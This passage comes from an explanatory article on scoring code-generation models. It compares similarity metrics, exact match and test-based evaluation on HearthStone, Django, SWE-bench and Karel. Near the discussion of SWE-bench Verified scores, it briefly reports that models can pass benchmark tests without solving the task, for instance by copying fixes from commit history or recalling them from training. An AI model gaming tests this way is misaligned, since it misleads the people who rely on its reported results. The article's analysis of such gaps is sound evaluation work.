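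BLEU-4 also handles short lines badly, because the whole score is zero if any of the four fractions is zero. The line `return False` has two tokens, so it contains no sequences of three or four, and plain BLEU-4 would give it zero even when it matches the reference exactly. Scripts avoid this by smoothing, for example by adding a small number to the counts, but their methods differ. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025) recommends standard BLEU-4 because open implementations such as sacrebleu make the scores easier to reproduce.

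### Does similar text mean working code?

Two hand-picked lines show that a similarity score can get the order wrong, but not how often it does.

On HearthStone, Sun and colleagues' system and Rabinovich and colleagues' system had almost the same BLEU score, 79.6 and 79.2, but exactly matched the reference code for 27.3% and 22.7% of the cards. Sun and colleagues explain this mismatch by saying that earlier systems wrote plausible code with wrong details. The evidence is weak, because the gap in exact matches is only three cards and may be due to chance.

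Yin and Neubig's results contain a clearer case. The retrieval baseline had a BLEU score of 62.5 but matched no cards, while their modified version of Dong and Lapata's system scored 62.8 and matched nine. If the two systems were equally good, one of them would get all nine matches only about 0.4% of the time. Retrieval does well on BLEU because it copies the boilerplate that cards share. The retrieval figure comes from Ling and colleagues' paper, so the two BLEU scores may have been computed with slightly different scripts.

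Chen and colleagues compared BLEU with test results rather than with exact match. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with hand-written tests, and sampled programs from a 12-billion-parameter version of their model Codex. On the four randomly chosen problems they plot, the BLEU scores of passing and failing programs overlap heavily, and failing programs often score higher than passing ones. Chen and colleagues don't give a correlation coefficient, so their result doesn't show how much information BLEU carries about whether a program passes.

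#### Lookalikes

Dristi and Dwyer tested cases where appearance and behaviour conflict, starting with 1,000 pairs of slow and fast programs that do the same thing. An ideal measure of behaviour would give every pair the same high score, but CodeBLEU's scores tracked how alike the two programs looked, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Some of that correlation is built in, because their measure of appearance combines edit similarity with syntax-tree similarity, and CodeBLEU also compares syntax trees. Still, the result confirms that CodeBLEU's data-flow component isn't enough to offset its other components.

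They then compared 100 equivalent pairs with 100 pairs that behave differently, and repeated the experiment ten times with new samples.

| Pair | Average CodeBLEU |
|---|---|
| Equivalent programs, one slow and one fast | 0.49 |
| Solutions to two different problems | 0.17 |
| A program and an altered copy that never gave the same output in testing | 0.97 |

CodeBLEU easily separates programs written for different problems, but it fails on broken programs that look like correct ones, scoring a broken copy about twice as high as a correct rewrite. The altered copies are an extreme case, but a system that has nearly learned a task makes errors like theirs, as the missing `'-'` shows.

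#### Correlations with test results

Three studies measured how closely similarity scores follow correctness across many generated programs.

In *Beyond BLEU* (2026), Näumann, Keidel and colleagues studied decompilation, the translation of machine code back into a more readable language. They generated random C programs that print a checksum of their intermediate results, had a language model decompile them, and ran the output to check whether the checksum was still right. They computed similarity scores by recompiling the output and comparing the resulting machine-level code with the original. Naik compared the answers that ten models gave to 421 short Python problems. In *Excision Score* (2025), Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues had nine models repair 984 buggy snippets in six programming languages, three times each.

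The table gives the correlation between each score and whether the program passes or fails. A value of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Programs | BLEU | CodeBLEU | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decompiled, from unoptimised machine code (Näumann and colleagues) | −0.03 | −0.05 | |
| Decompiled, from optimised machine code (Näumann and colleagues) | 0.18 | 0.35 | |
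| Short Python functions (Naik) | | | 0.19 |
| Bug repairs (Gruzinov and colleagues) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The most likely reason for the spread is that correct programs can differ from the reference more in some tasks than in others. In the bug repairs, every model starts from the same code and the reference changes only about 5% of it, so a program that closely resembles the reference has probably fixed the bug. A function written from scratch can take many correct forms. None of these studies includes Django, but its descriptions determine most of each line, so I would expect a correlation closer to the one for bug repairs, at least for systems trained on Django's style. Even a correlation of 0.51 leaves about three quarters of the variation in test results unexplained.

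Gruzinov and colleagues' own measure, the Excision Score, had a higher correlation, 0.64. It removes the text that the buggy code, the reference and the model's output all share, then compares what is left. To show why this helps, they added the same 2,000 to 3,000 random characters to the start of all three texts. The correlation fell to about 0.45 for BLEU and about 0.40 for edit similarity, while the Excision Score was unaffected. On a second dataset, with larger edits, none of the measures was significantly better than the others.

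*Previously on... Automating Code Review* describes a code review system whose median CodeBLEU was above 80%, but any small change to the original code would score highly on this measure, even if it was the wrong change. The Excision Score, which relies on removing the earlier version of the code, can't be used on Django because its lines have no earlier version. HearthStone's boilerplate also raises every system's score, whether or not the card's effect is right.

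In programming contests, where solutions vary widely, a program's similarity to a correct solution is almost no guide to whether it is correct. Lu and colleagues took about 27,000 sets of three programs, each with two correct solutions and one incorrect solution to the same problem, and tested whether a correct solution was more similar to the other correct one than to the incorrect one. The average difference in similarity was 0.04 standard deviations with BLEU and 0.06 with CodeBLEU. Their own measure, which compares graphs of how statements depend on each other, reached 0.16, still below the 0.2 conventionally considered a small effect.

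If every program above a similarity cut-off were counted as correct, a cut-off strict enough to keep out wrong programs would also reject most of the right ones. Meeus and colleagues provide a test with functions in several languages. When the cut-off for edit similarity was set so that only 1% of functions that behaved differently passed, only 14% to 27% of those that behaved alike passed.

### Does similarity agree with human judgement?

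Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues (2022), in *Out of the BLEU*, asked how large a difference in score has to be before people agree on which system is better. They tested six similarity scores on the HearthStone dataset and on CoNaLa, which consists mostly of single lines of Python. Developers rated each program from 0 to 4 for how helpful it was in solving the problem. Twelve developers rated the CoNaLa programs, with an average of 4.5 ratings per program, and four rated every HearthStone program.

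CoNaLa had only five real systems and HearthStone two, too few to estimate a threshold. So the researchers created artificial systems by replacing some of a real system's outputs with ones that people had rated higher or lower. They then checked how often the system with the better score in a pair also had the better human ratings.

On CoNaLa, when the gap was under five points, none of the six scores agreed with the raters at least 95% of the time. On HearthStone, a gap of two points was enough for that level of agreement. The best scores overall were ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of tokens that two programs share in the same order, and ChrF, which compares sequences of one to six characters. Evtikhiev and colleagues prefer ChrF to both BLEU and CodeBLEU.

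By this standard, the 0.4-point gap between 79.2 and 79.6 gives no reason to prefer either HearthStone system. ReCode's 0.2-point lead in BLEU on Django, 84.7 against 84.5, was statistically significant in Hayati and colleagues' test. But Django's lines of code are more like CoNaLa's than like HearthStone's classes, and on CoNaLa a lead that size was far too small to predict which system people would prefer.

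The thresholds are rough guides. The HearthStone figure is based on mixtures of just two real systems, and both datasets contain output from older models. Dristi and Dwyer also object that nobody ran the programs. This matters if the ratings are supposed to show correctness, but less if the aim is to learn whether a program would help someone, which is what partial credit is meant to reflect.

### The case for partial credit

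#### Telling weak systems apart

Exact match can't show which system is better when nearly every program scores zero. In Naik's study, the ten models matched at most 5.5% of the references on HumanEval and 0.4% on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. Exact match showed no significant difference in any of 90 comparisons between models. BLEU showed a difference in more of them and was better than CodeBLEU at telling models apart.

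A similarity score can distinguish between systems and still rank them in the wrong order. On MBPP, CodeQwen scored higher than GPT-4 on BLEU (31.7 to 30.1) and edit similarity (0.474 to 0.458), but its programs passed the tests on 61.9% of problems, compared with 80.2% for GPT-4's. On HumanEval, GPT-4 was ahead on all three measures. Similarity scores may help developers notice that a weak system is improving, but a small lead in one of them is poor evidence that a system writes more working code.

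#### Estimating editing effort

The other argument is that programmers can use a program that is almost right. Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, tested this with 49 professional programmers. Each saw HumanEval problems with a reference solution and a program from one of five models. They rated how useful the program would be as a starting point and how much effort it would take to turn it into a correct solution like the reference.

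Of 213 programs that failed their tests, 90 (42%) still got an average rating of at least "somewhat useful". In one example, a counting function fails its tests, but adding a call to `abs` to remove a minus sign fixes it. Ratings of usefulness and effort had a correlation of 0.94, so programmers value near-correct code because it is easy to fix.

It is less clear whether similarity scores measure the effort needed to repair a program. Rated effort had a correlation of 0.48 with edit similarity, 0.36 with BLEU, and 0.62 with whether the program passed its tests. This is surprising, because raters were asked about the effort needed to reach something like the reference, which should have favoured edit similarity. Tests probably did better because a program that passes needs no repair, however different it looks. Among programs that failed, the similarity scores were the better guide to usefulness.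 Combining test results with edit similarity raised the correlation with usefulness by 14%.

The exact correlations may not carry over to ordinary use. Dibia and colleagues chose their problems so that test results and edit similarity would disagree on about two thirds of them, compared with 30% in an ordinary sample from their largest model. The participants also estimated the effort of editing the code without editing it.

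Some papers use "editing effort" as another name for edit similarity, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Naik reports a rank correlation of 0.72 between editing effort and CodeBERTScore, which compares programs using a neural network, but calculates editing effort with the edit-similarity formula. The result is therefore a correlation between two measures of how similar a program is to its reference, and it adds no evidence about how long people spend fixing code.

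Edit distance is much better at the narrower task of predicting which of two repairs that pass the tests developers will find easier to review. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, put one or two small bugs into each of 400 working Python programs and asked models to repair them. For each repair, they measured how many more tokens it changed than the smallest possible fix, as a share of the program's length. Three developers then chose the easier repair to review in each of 100 pairs where both repairs passed the tests. When they reached a decision, they chose the repair with less unnecessary change 94.8% of the time.

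This task is easier than scoring Django lines because the repairs already work, so the measure doesn't have to detect mistakes, and because it starts from code the user already has. In one case, GPT-5.4 fixed a one-line bug by deleting five lines and adding 60, and its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. Judged by test results alone, the two repairs would be equally good. Distance can mislead here too. When Zhu and colleagues examined 100 repairs with large excess changes, about 18% of the clear cases were valid alternative fixes.

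Recent work often uses similarity scores as secondary measures. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) uses pass@k, which depends on running tests, as its main measure of correctness. It reports CodeBLEU and ROUGE-L only to show how closely the generated code resembles the reference.

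## Scoring programs by running tests

Test-based scoring runs a program against a set of tests and counts it as correct only if it passes all of them. Each test sets up a situation and checks the outcome. For the line that should put the first part of a language code into `base_lang`, a test could make `get_language` return "en-gb" and check that `base_lang` becomes "en". Any line that produces this result passes, whichever functions it uses.

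For code that belongs to a larger project, the procedure looks like this:

1. Install the versions of Python, the project and its libraries that the tests expect. Many benchmarks store this setup as a container, a package that recreates the same environment on any machine.
2. Run the tests on the reference program. If it fails, the environment or the tests are at fault, and someone has to repair the item before using it.
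3. Put the generated program where the reference stood.
4. Run the tests in isolation, with a time limit. Start each program in a fresh copy of the environment, so that files left behind by one can't affect the next.
5. Count the program as correct if every test passes. A crash, a timeout or a syntax error is a failure.

Isolation also protects the machine from generated code, which nobody has read before it runs. Chen and colleagues trained Codex on code from GitHub, which is known to contain malicious programs. They ran its output inside gVisor, a layer that keeps a program away from the real operating system, and blocked any network connection that the experiment didn't need.

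Researchers moved from exact-match scoring to running tests between about 2019 and 2021. One group adopted tests in 2019 to score programs generated from pseudo-code, and another did so in 2020 for translations between programming languages. In 2021, Chen and colleagues argued that Python written from English descriptions should be scored the same way, mainly because programmers already judge code by testing it. Their HumanEval problems and the APPS set both came out that year with tests included.

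### Several attempts per problem: pass@k

A language model that chooses its words partly at random can write a different program each time. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k programs sampled for a problem passes every test. One could sample exactly k programs per problem and count the problems with at least one success, but luck affects that result a lot. Chen and colleagues instead sample a larger number, n, and count the c programs that pass. They then calculate how often a random choice of k programs from the n would include a passing one:

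$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose k of the n programs, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose k that all fail.

Suppose 3 of 10 programs pass. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five programs from the ten and 21 ways to choose five from the seven failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.917. If fewer than k programs fail, every choice of k programs includes one that passes, and pass@k is 1. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

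Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, which gives 0.832, is a biased estimate and on average too low. With their usual n of 200, the numbers of combinations become huge, so their script multiplies simple fractions instead. In the example, the chance that all five fail is 3/8 × 4/9 × 5/10, or 0.083.

Two models with the same pass@1 can differ greatly at higher k. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 and a pass@5 of 50%. A model that solves every problem in five of ten attempts also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@5 is 99.6%.

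A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can pick out a working program from the k samples. The best version of Codex solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem and 77.5% with 100. When Chen and colleagues chose one of the 100 by highest average token probability, without using the tests, it solved 44.5%. Exact-match scores on Django are based on one program per description, so pass@1 is the natural counterpart.

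### Running Django's own tests

In an August 2026 study, Shibaev and colleagues tested models on whole methods, which avoids the difficulty of running isolated lines. They took the methods from version 4.0.4 of the Django web framework and scored the models' code with its official test suite.

Their benchmark has 359 test methods with a median length of four lines, and sets three tasks for each. In generation, the model gets a description of the method and the file without the method's body, and writes the body. In completion, it gets the first half of the method, without the description, and writes the rest. In repair, it has to find and fix the one broken method in the file, using the error output from the tests. Most of the broken methods are failed attempts by smaller models. For the 61 methods that every smaller model got right, the researchers shuffled the code's tokens instead.

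About 78% of these methods had no documentation, so the researchers had the language model DeepSeek-R1 write a description for each. According to its description, the method `Article.save` sets the `created` date to today if the article is new. The original code checks this with `if not self.id:`. A model that wrote `if self.id is None:` would fail exact match but pass the tests, as long as new articles have no `id`.

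Running all of Django's tests for every answer would be slow, so the researchers first worked out which tests depend on which method. They replaced a method's body with `return None`, ran the whole suite and recorded which tests failed. They then used those tests to score every model's version of that method. If no tests failed, they dropped the method, because both a working version and an empty one would pass.

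This procedure leaves a small gap. A test that only checks that a method returns `None` for bad input would pass with the empty version in place, so the procedure leaves it off the method's list. A model's version could then return something else for bad input and still pass all the listed tests.

The table gives pass@1 for six of the models, with one attempt per method.

| Model | Generation (%) | Completion (%) | Repair (%) |
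|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.0 | 76.6 | 78.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.4 | 78.3 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5 | 84.7 | 78.0 | 79.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.7 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.6 | 64.9 | 61.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64.1 | 60.2 | 47.4 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better. The researchers included the commercial models to check that the tasks were solvable, not to rank them. Each method counts for 0.28 percentage points, and the best generation score, 316 out of 359 methods, has a 95% interval of roughly 84.7% to 91.4%. Memorised Django code could raise these scores, as it could exact-match scores.

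The study's main finding is that extra training on tasks like those in SWE-bench can raise a model's score on that benchmark but lower it on another repair task. OpenHands LM, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with this training, rose from 7.0% to 37.2% on SWE-bench Verified but fell from 47.4% to 13.9% on Django repair. A test-based score is evidence about the task the tests cover and may not carry over even to other work on the same project.

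Some of the drops in score came from how the answers were formatted. A smaller model, SWE-agent-LM-7B, scored 5.9% on generation, compared with 52.9% for its base model. In 113 cases where the base model had passed, SWE-agent-LM-7B's answer never ran because it had wrapped the code in markup that the scoring script couldn't read. When the researchers let it work as an agent for up to ten steps, as it was trained to do, it scored 24.5%. Test-based scoring ignores how the code itself is written, but it also depends on how answers are prepared for running.

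Django also supplies 46% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It supplies 850 of the 2,294 tasks in the full SWE-bench, or 37%, according to Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*. In each task, a system receives the project's code and a report of a problem, then submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The patch has to pass two groups of hidden tests, one that fails on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and one that already passes and should still pass afterwards.

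### Wrong programs that pass

The line that Yin and Neubig's system wrote for `base_lang`, with `split()` instead of `split('-')`, shows how a wrong program can pass.

| `get_language()` returns | Correct line gives | Wrong line gives | Test result for the wrong line |
|---|---|---|---|
| `'de'` | `'de'` | `'de'` | pass |
| `'pt-br'` | `'pt'` | `'pt-br'` | fail |

A tester who tried only German would count the faulty line as correct, a false positive. The line also gets a high BLEU score but an exact-match score of 0.

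More tests help, but the choice of inputs matters more than their number. Suppose a program fails only on language codes with a hyphen, and one code in ten has one. A single test with a hyphenated code would expose the error. If the tester picks codes at random, eight tests would all miss it 43% of the time, and it would take 29 to bring that below 5%.

HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem. According to *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the EvalPlus project added about 80 times as many in 2023 and showed that the original tests were not enough to establish correctness.

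SWE-bench uses tests from real projects, but these can miss errors too. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the benchmark's scoring script runs only the test files that the original fix changed, so a patch can break another part of the project and still pass. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two audits of passing patches. One found that an average of 7.8% were wrong across three systems tested on SWE-bench Verified. In the other, people read 251 patches from an early GPT-4 system and found that 12.75% had passed although they were wrong.

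Yu and colleagues found a higher rate by having GPT-5 write stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 first wrote tests for lines near the fix that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote patches with subtle errors that still passed, and added tests to catch them. Of 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading systems, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new tests. The systems' scores fell by 14.6 points on average, and the top system dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

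In one of their examples, the task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program. That program's settings must be text, so the original fix converts the password with `str(passwd)`. The original test used only the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five patches passed without the conversion, but they would fail for a password stored as a number. As Yu and colleagues summarize it, the task doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a test that uses one is arguably too strict.

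Some of the new tests were too strict. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks and found 53 whose new tests required details of the original fix. They revised or removed those tests before calculating the results above. Excluding the 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683 and the average fall to 11.2 points.

Yu and colleagues describe the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) objects that this is a share of tasks, so it doesn't measure how many of the 2,184 rejected patches were valid. Yu and colleagues also read 100 of those patches and sorted them by type of error, mostly faulty logic (47) and incomplete fixes (35), but they report no estimate of how many were correct. The true share of wrong patches could be below 19.8% if the new tests reject valid patches, or above it if the tests still miss errors.

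### Correct programs that fail

Tests can also produce false negatives by rejecting working code. The line `base_lang = get_language().partition('-')[0]` gives the right answer for both "de" and "pt-br". But if a tester replaced the language code with a stand-in object whose only method is `split`, the line would fail, even though it works in Django.

SWE-bench's tests come from the change that originally fixed each problem, so they sometimes require details that nobody told the system about. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, give two examples from Django:

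- A date-selection widget crashed when someone submitted a very large year. The tests require a fix to return exactly "0-0-0", but the task doesn't state what to return. The widget returns other invalid dates unchanged, so a patch could reasonably do the same here. It would prevent the crash but fail the test.
- A template filter returned an empty string when it should have joined two pieces of text, one of which Django hadn't yet evaluated. One of the tests adds two unevaluated whole numbers outside the filter. A patch that repairs only the filter, which is all the task describes, fails that test.

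OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found 82 of 138 hard tasks faulty and identified two kinds of unfair test. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, and in another 18.8%, they checked behaviour that the description left out. For example, one fix to the mathematics library SymPy solved three problems. The task describes only one of them, but OpenAI notes that the tests cover all three.

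To estimate how common unfair tests are in the whole benchmark, Aggarwal and Hu gave two language models each task's description and tests and asked whether every reasonable fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models answered no. On tasks with known answers, this method caught 89% of those with over-specific tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks (23%) in SWE-bench Verified and 258 of the 731 public tasks (35%) in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor.

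Leading systems solved 31% of the flagged tasks in Verified and 88% of the rest. Part of that gap could be because the flagged tasks are harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the test requirements that the task descriptions didn't support, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 1,331 (61%) passed the looser tests.

Any weaker test will let more programs through, whether or not the original was unfair. As a control, the model also loosened tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. The difference between this rate and the rate for flagged tests supports the judges' flags, but some of the 1,331 patches may be wrong in the part that the looser tests no longer check. The researchers treat the resulting gain of 33 to 60 tasks per system as an upper bound.

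#### Adding the two errors together

The correction for exact match, C = M(1 − g) + (1 − M)f, also applies to test scores. Here M is the share of programs that pass, g is the share of passing programs that are wrong, and f is the share of failing programs that are correct.

In Yu and colleagues' data, 30 systems passed an average of 73.6% of the tasks. Removing the patches that failed the stronger tests lowers this to 59.0%. Adding all of Aggarwal and Hu's rescued patches, about 44 tasks per system, raises it to roughly 68%. This estimate is rough because the two lists of 30 systems may differ and both adjustments may be too large. But the errors are similar in size and opposite in direction, so a test score near 74% could be too high or too low.

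The systems' rankings are also unreliable. All 30 systems changed rank under the stronger tests, and 28 changed rank when Aggarwal and Hu counted the rescued patches.

### SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2026

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July it withdrew that recommendation, after estimating in its own audit that about 30% of Pro's public tasks were broken. Some of those tasks had overly strict tests, and others had tests that covered so little that incomplete fixes could pass.

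The evaluation company Vals AI has archived SWE-bench Verified because scores have little room left to rise. Its page for the benchmark, dated 1 September 2026, lists Claude Opus 5 first, with 97.0%.

That score is hard to reconcile with the audits. A model that solves 97% of 500 tasks fails only 15, so it must have passed at least 102 of the 117 tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged and at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI found faulty. OpenAI had called those 82 extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model. Aggarwal and Hu suggest that a model could pass such a test by guessing the missing detail, inferring it from the surrounding code, or remembering it from training.

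The score alone can't show which of these happened, but memorisation is a real possibility. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that Anthropic's release notes for the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 mention signs of memorisation on some SWE-bench problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that models can also pass tests without solving the task, for instance by copying the fix from a project's commit history.

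### Results that change from run to run

A test can give different results on the same program, whereas exact match always gives the same result for the same two programs. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) defines a flaky test as one that both passes and fails on the same version of the code. A test of `Article.save` could be flaky if it records the current date, saves an article and compares the two dates, because it will fail if midnight falls between the first two steps. Other causes are often harder to find. The test code and logs revealed the cause for only 42% of 86 flaky tests that exercised whole applications.

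Because a program has to pass every test, small failure rates add up. If each of 100 tests failed by accident once in 1,000 runs, about 9.5% of correct programs would fail at least one. Most of these programs would pass if the failed tests were rerun.

Test results also depend on the machine that runs the tests. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) lists network access, computing resources and the installation of libraries among the factors. For reasons like these, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* evaluation uses only 484 of the 500 tasks. Omitting the other 16 seems to matter little, since it would move GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

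Effects can be larger on other benchmarks. Anthropic compared six settings for memory and processing power on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Scores under the most and least generous settings differed by six points, according to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026). Some of that gap came from spurious failures, but the most generous settings also let the agents solve more problems. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found in *Benchmarks as Software* that 28 of these tasks were defective. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking.

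The systems being tested also vary from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models. The pass@1 score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they chose. This would happen even with stable tests, because an agent can write a different patch each time. Exact-match scores would have the same problem if a system's output varied.

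### Cost, coverage and direction of error

| | Exact match | Running tests |
|---|---|---|
| What each item needs | a reference program | tests and a working environment |
| Code it can score | any fragment, including `else:` | code that can run in its surroundings |
| Wrong programs counted as right | rare if the references are sound | common if the tests are thin |
| Correct programs counted as wrong | any that differ from the reference | any that miss a detail the tests insist on |
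| Same verdict when repeated | yes | usually |
| Likely direction of error | too low | either |

Most of the cost of test-based scoring is incurred before any program runs. To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks, and unfair tests still got through. Language models have made some of this work cheaper. Yu and colleagues spent about $5 for each task whose tests they managed to strengthen. Vals AI lists a cost of $1.29 per task for Claude Opus 5, but this covers the agent's work, which anyone scoring the same patches by exact match would also have to pay for.

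Tests also cover only part of a project. Shibaev and colleagues had to leave out every method that Django's test suite didn't check, so their results apply only to the tested parts. Exact match needs no tests, so all 1,805 lines of the older dataset count towards M.

If the references are sound, an exact-match score of 72% means that at least 72% of the programs work. A test score of 72% does not establish that minimum, because some of the passing programs may be wrong. A reader would need evidence that the tests catch the mistakes systems actually make, such as a missing hyphen, before treating the test score as a minimum.

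## What happens when the same programs are scored both ways

Several research teams have compared a system's programs with stored references and also run them. The two scores together give an estimate of f, the correct share of the non-matches, without anyone reading the failures. If E is the share of programs that pass when run, and every exact match passes too, then

$$f = \frac{E - M}{1 - M}$$

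This rearranges the correction formula used for hand checks and replaces corrected accuracy with E. The estimate's accuracy depends on the quality of the tests, because a wrong program that passes them also counts towards f.

### Rewarding programs that work

Bunel and colleagues trained the same kind of network in several ways on Karel, a language for steering a robot around a grid. Karel programs can contain loops and conditions but no variables. The researchers generated random programs, about a million of them for training, and filtered out those that had no visible effect or contained pointless actions, such as a right turn followed immediately by a left turn. They ran each program on random grids and kept six pairs, each showing a grid before and after the run. They gave the network five of the pairs, and it had to write a program that reproduced them. The program passed only if it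 also got the held-out sixth pair right.

The basic method, imitation, trains a system to make the reference program as probable as possible. The other methods trained an imitation-trained system further, with a reward of 1 for any program that passed all six pairs and 0 otherwise. One version applied this reward to randomly sampled programs, and another to the most probable programs from a beam search. A third rewarded a group of attempts if at least one worked, and a fourth also favoured programs that finish in fewer steps. The researchers repeated everything with only 10,000 training programs.

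| Training | M, full data (%) | Pass all six (%) | f (%) | M, small data (%) | Pass all six (%) | f (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 39.94 | 71.91 | 53 | 8.93 | 12.58 | 4 |
| Reward, random samples | 34.74 | 68.39 | 52 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward, most probable programs | 8.21 | 75.72 | 74 | 17.63 | 25.28 | 9 |
| Reward, groups of attempts | 31.25 | 76.20 | 65 | 16.31 | 23.72 | 9 |
| Reward, groups and fewer steps | 32.17 | 77.12 | 66 | 16.63 | 24.24 | 9 |

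For imitation on the full data, f is (71.91 − 39.94) / (100 − 39.94), or 53%. I calculated the other values of f in the same way.

Rewarding the most probable programs cut exact match by almost 32 points, but the share of passing programs rose by 3.8 points. Anyone who tracked only exact match would have abandoned a method that was working. The rise, about 95 of roughly 2,500 test programs, is unlikely to be sampling error. Even under the least favorable assumption, that the two systems never failed on the same item, z would be about 2.6.

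Bunel and colleagues found that the top generated programs had become variations of one program, differing only in actions that cancel out, such as four left turns in a row. A program with these extra actions ends in the same place, but it has almost no chance of matching the reference because the researchers had filtered pointless actions out of the references. This probably explains much of why exact-match accuracy was only 8.21%. Rewarding groups of attempts reduced the problem, and exact-match accuracy recovered to 31.25%.

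Rewarding behaviour doesn't have to lower M. With little training data, the same reward roughly doubled both scores. In that setting, 87% of the imitation-trained system's programs failed, so there were many broken programs to turn into working ones. Many of the new working programs were also identical to their references.

### A stricter test on the same task

Passing six examples doesn't prove that a program is equivalent to the reference. Bunel and colleagues chose the examples so that at least one reaches every condition in the reference, but a program can reach a condition without ever taking one of its branches. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Program Synthesis with Query*, found that the six examples covered 88% of a program's branches on average.

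They raised the coverage to more than 97% by adding random examples, and counted a program as functionally equivalent only if it passed 100 of them. They then retrained two existing Karel systems on the standard kind of examples. Bunel and colleagues' system matched 41.16% of the references and passed the stricter test on 48.52%, so f was about 13%. A later system, which runs its unfinished program as it writes it, matched 37.36% and passed on 47.60%, so f was about 16%.

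These values are far below the 53% for imitation with six examples, although M is nearly the same. Part of the gap may come from the retraining, because Huang and colleagues kept the version of each system with the best exact match. But the longer, stricter test is the more likely cause. If the two versions were equally good, about a third of the programs that pass six examples would fail the longer test.

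The system receives only five pairs of grids, which specify the program loosely. The 53% is therefore closer to the share of non-matching programs that satisfy those pairs, and the 13% is closer to the share that are equivalent to the reference.

#### Changing only when the search stops

Huang and colleagues also tested a system that writes short programs to process lists of numbers, searching through candidates for up to five seconds. One rule ended the search as soon as a program fitted the five examples, while the other ended it only when every statement matched the reference.

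For programs of four statements, the first rule gave 32.81% exact match and 80.26% functional equivalence. Of the programs that failed exact match, 71% were working alternatives that the search found before the reference. The other rule gave 81.21% on both measures, so none of the programs that failed exact match worked. Exact match was 48 points higher under this rule, but the share of working programs hardly changed.

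The second rule requires the answer in advance, so no real user could apply it. It is useful as an experiment because it shows how much M can change for reasons unrelated to whether a system can solve the problem.

### Translating functions between languages

*Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (2020) introduced TransCoder, which translates functions between C++, Java and Python. Its developers took test functions from GeeksforGeeks, a website that publishes solutions to the same problem in several languages. They compared each translation with the published version and ran both on the same inputs. A translation passed if the outputs all matched.

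| Direction | Identical to the reference (%) | Pass (%) | f (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ to Java | 3.1 | 60.9 | 60 |
| C++ to Python | 6.7 | 44.5 | 41 |
| Java to C++ | 24.7 | 80.9 | 75 |
| Java to Python | 3.7 | 35.0 | 33 |
| Python to C++ | 4.9 | 32.2 | 29 |
| Python to Java | 0.8 | 24.7 | 24 |

These functions are very tightly specified by a complete program in another language, and the published solutions use similar algorithms. Exact match still rejected most of the working translations. The BLEU score for C++ to Java was 85.4, so many of the rejected translations must have been very close to their references. A function can involve dozens of small choices, and differing from the reference on any one of them prevents a match.

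Exact match is also a poor measure of which translation directions are hard. C++ to Java ranked second of the six by tests but fifth by exact match.

*Summarize and Generate to Back-translate* (2022) compared TransCoder with a translation system built on PLBART, a language model for code, and counted the exact matches among the programs that passed. When 464 Java functions were translated to Python, 218 of TransCoder's translations passed, including 17 exact matches, while 188 of the PLBART system's passed, including 24 exact matches. The system with more matches therefore had fewer working translations. This is weak evidence of a real reversal, because a difference of seven matches is small, and the difference of 30 passes could also be chance if there were enough functions that only one system translated correctly. From Python to Java, TransCoder was slightly ahead on both counts.

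E can also shift between papers. The exact-match rate here is 17 out of 464, or 3.7%, the same as in TransCoder's original results, but the pass rate is 218 out of 464, or 47%, compared with 35.0% in the original. The tests or the setup probably changed.

### Database queries

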